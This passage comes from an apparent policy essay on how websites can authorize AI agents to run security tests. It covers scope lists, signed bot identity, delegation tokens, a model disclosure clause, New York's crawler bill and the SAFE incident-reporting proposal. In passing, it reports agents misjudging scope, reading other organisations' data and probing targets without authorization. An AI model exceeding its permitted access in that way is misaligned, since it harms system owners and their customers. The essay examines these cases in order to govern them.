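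European law gives such signals more weight. Copyright owners in the EU can opt out of most automated mining of their online works if they do so in a machine-readable way, and companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to follow robots.txt when they crawl for training data. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg held that a ban on automated programs, written in ordinary prose in a photo agency's terms of use, was not a machine-readable opt-out given the technology of 2021. Today's agents read such prose easily, so the same words might count now, and an operator whose agent can read them would have trouble arguing that they were in the wrong format.

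### Lists, signatures and delegation

Some of the proposals for clearer permission concern where an agent may go, and others concern who sent it.

HackerOne already lets companies enter their scope as a structured list, with each website or app marked as eligible or ineligible for reports. An operator's software can download the list before a run. A separate program then checks each address the agent tries to contact and blocks any that is not on the list. This check does not depend on the agent's judgment, which is an advantage because agents have often misjudged their scope in tests. Fixed fields are also safer to read than prose, because a program that accepts only a host name, a number and a date will not follow an instruction hidden in a paragraph.

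A list works only if the owner writes it carefully. A single entry that covers every subdomain of a company's website may include sites that other companies run, as GitHub warns its testers.

Identifying the visitor is harder. Most software identifies itself with a user-agent string, a label that it sends with each request, but any program can claim to be Chrome. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under development at the IETF, adds a cryptographic signature:

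1. The company responsible for the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key and states where to find the public one and when the signature expires.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature.
4. If it matches, the website knows which domain's key signed the request and can admit, slow down or refuse the agent.

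The signature proves that the sender controls a key, but not that the sender means well, since a criminal can also register a domain and sign requests. It would still help an owner tell an honest operator's test from an attack and find someone to contact if they want the test to stop.

The company that signs is often the agent's developer. A signature from ChatGPT's agent identifies OpenAI but not the customer who gave the agent its task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap by building on the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. In this scheme, a person logs in and receives a token that proves who they are, and the agent has its own token that describes it. The person then issues a delegation token that links the two and states what the agent may do and for how long. A website can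 check all three tokens before it lets the agent in. The paper also proposes translating a user's plain-language instructions into access rules that software can enforce.

This would make it much easier to establish who is accountable for an agent, but it would not establish what the computer's owner allows. If CodeWall's agent had presented flawless credentials to Lilli, they would have proved that CodeWall sent it, but McKinsey's consent would have been as doubtful as before.

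A website can also require identification in its terms, as Amazon does for AI agents. The legal effect probably depends on how the site enforces the requirement. If anyone can view a page and the site only blocks unsigned bots, the check resembles Ryanair's Shield program, which the Delaware court did not treat as a gate. If only operators whose keys the owner has approved can open the page, the check works like a login, and an agent that bypassed it would be much more likely to lack authorization.

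### A clause for agents

Suppose an online shop wants agents to test its website. It could add these six lines to its disclosure policy:

| Line of the clause | What it settles | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| "AI agents may test shop.example.com and api.example.com without a person approving each step. We authorize no testing of any other host." | Which systems are in scope, and whether agents may work unsupervised | Whether the shop's cloud supplier agrees |
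| "All of one operator's agents together may send two requests a second." | Whether the limit applies to each agent or to the whole fleet | Whether a faster agent loses its authorization |
| "Agents may read only the data in test accounts that we supply." | Whether proving a flaw justifies opening a customer's record | Whether a court would treat this as a limit on areas or on conduct |
| "An agent must stop if it receives anyone else's data, is redirected to another host or causes repeated server errors." | When the test is over | Whether the agent will notice and obey |
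| "Operators must first register a signing key and the email address of a person who can halt the agent. We admit 50 operators at a time." | Who accepted the terms, and whom to notify | Whether the operator is honest or can pay for damage |
| "This permission ends on 30 June 2027, or earlier if we email the operator to withdraw it." | Whether an old copy of the policy still counts | What happens to data the operator already holds |

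The line on hosts would have resolved the largest unknown in the McKinsey case, and the line on data would have ruled out reading employees' search histories.

The cap on operators limits the total traffic. Fifty operators at two requests a second can send at most 100 requests a second, and the shop can make sure its servers cope with that. Without the cap, 5,000 strangers who each kept to the limit could send 10,000 requests a second. But the cap also means the policy is no longer open to everyone, and an agent that finds it at 3 a.m. has to wait until its operator registers. That delay seems worthwhile because it gives a person a reason to read the policy before the test begins.

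The shop could reduce the legal uncertainty with one more sentence: "The lines on hosts, registration and expiry define what we authorize, and breaking any other line ends only our promise not to sue." An agent that sent three requests a second would then breach the shop's rules, but its access would still be authorized. This follows the distinction in *Van Buren* between areas and circumstances. To protect its customers, the shop might prefer to include the line on data among those that define authorization. A court would still decide whether breaking that line makes access unauthorized, but it would know what the shop had meant.

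Software can enforce the policy's lines on hosts, rate and expiry, and it can easily detect redirects and server errors. Recognising a real customer's data is harder, so the shop should clearly mark its test accounts so that a simple filter can halt the run when an unmarked record appears. This prevents further disclosures, but the agent will already have received the first record without the customer's agreement.

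### Compulsory identification in New York

In the invented clause, only operators who want permission to test have to identify themselves. New York's legislature has voted for a much wider duty on software that visits news websites. The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a crawler as any software that accesses a website, and expressly includes an "AI agent". On a covered news site, the crawler would have to send an accurate user-agent string naming the software, its version and the company behind it, and disclose every purpose the content could be used for.

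An operator would violate the act by deploying a noncompliant crawler that burdens a news site or causes it economic harm. The state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Publishers could not sue under the act, but they could obtain subpoenas to identify suspected violators before any lawsuit began.

The trade group News/Media Alliance argues in *First in the Nation Legislation* that crawlers with hidden identities overwhelm local newspapers and broadcasters with millions of hits a day. Publishers are also lobbying for a similar federal bill, introduced in July, as Abu-Fadel (2026) describes in *More than 300 publishers press Congress on stealth bot bill*.

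EFF and other civil society groups asked Governor Kathy Hochul in August to veto the New York bill. In their letter, which EFF quotes, they argue that anonymous crawling supports journalism, academic research and security work. For example, the news site The Markup used crawlers that appeared as ordinary Firefox browsers to investigate whether Amazon favoured its own brands. This let it see the results that shoppers would see.

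That example shows the harm a general duty to identify would do, but the New York bill would probably not have affected the investigation, because Amazon's shop is not a news site. The letter also describes the bill as "criminalizing" automated access, although the penalties are civil. The objection is stronger as a warning about later laws. *Policy Pulse* points out that New York's first-in-the-nation laws often become templates, and that researchers cannot study how a website detects bots while announcing that they are running one. The technology trade association NetChoice objected in June, in its *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026), that the bill's definitions would cover cybersecurity scanning.

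Identification also does little to reduce the load on websites, since an identified agent can still bring one down. The Internet Archive (2026) called excessive scraping the real problem and noted that the bill would not help Wikipedia.

The duty to disclose purposes fits autonomous agents particularly badly, because an operator who gives an agent an open-ended goal may not know in advance what the agent will do with a page. The lawyers Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, doubt that a user-agent string can hold everything the bill requires and find it unclear what counts as a single violation.

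The legislature passed the bill on 5 June 2026. It was still awaiting Hochul's signature on 13 October, according to Martinez and colleagues. By 23 November she had acted on a batch of 61 bills and vetoed 21, including one that would have made generative AI systems warn users about inaccurate answers (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). Her decision on the crawler bill is unconfirmed. The bill would take effect 90 days after becoming law, so it cannot be in force before January 2027.

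Requiring identification is easier to justify when someone wants extra permission than when they only want to read public pages. A shop, for example, can reasonably ask for the name of anyone who wants its permission to break into its database.

### Forged rules and blanket refusals

Machine-readable rules are as easy to forge as prose. Foudil and Shafranovich warn that an attacker who controls a website can rewrite its security.txt file, and that on sites where users create their own pages, a user may be able to take over the file's address. They recommend that owners sign the file and that researchers check the signature, but researchers must still decide whether to trust the key. If an agent fetches the key from the same compromised website, a valid signature doesn't show that the owner wrote the file. Operators should get the key from somewhere else, such as a disclosure platform, before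 the run starts.

Owners may also use clearer policies to refuse agents. If the HackerOne programs that don't mention automated testing had to either allow or ban it, many would probably ban it, because a ban takes one line to write, while permission means reviewing reports and monitoring traffic. Honest operators would then know whether they were allowed to test but have fewer places to do it, and criminals would ignore the bans.

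Legislators could limit an owner's power to refuse testing by agents. Latvia's defence ministry states in the explanatory note to its draft law on security research that organisations may not use restrictive program terms to narrow researchers' statutory rights. An owner's ban on agents might therefore have no effect on testing that the statute allowed. For ordinary companies, though, it seems better to let the owner decide while agents still go out of scope, because the owner and its customers bear the damage. The case for overriding a refusal is stronger for a hospital or a power grid, where the public also suffers if a flaw is not found.

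### Reporting what went wrong

Agents will sometimes break even a clear policy. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed a system for reporting such incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report when an AI system accesses another organisation's system without authorization or breaches confidential information. They would also report some near misses, and cases where an agent keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorized.

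Members would notify the affected organisation as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. They would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions and credentials, which would help settle disputes about what the operator told it to do.

The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that an agent's belief that it was in a simulation does not remove the duty to report. Anthropic's incidents would therefore have been reportable. CodeWall's might not have been, even if CodeWall had been a member, because Price regards McKinsey's policy as authorization and could have concluded in good faith that he had nothing to report. It would be better to require a report of any access to another organisation's system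 unless the operator can point to written permission naming that system.

SAFE also offers no formal safe harbor, so a company that reports unauthorized access may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue it. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the alliance modelled the program on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety. Pilots have a reason to use that system because American regulators generally waive penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. A private alliance cannot bind prosecutors or outside victims, but its members could at least promise not to sue one another over incidents reported on time. In August 2026 SAFE was still a draft, and the alliance was inviting comments through a process hosted by the Linux Foundation.
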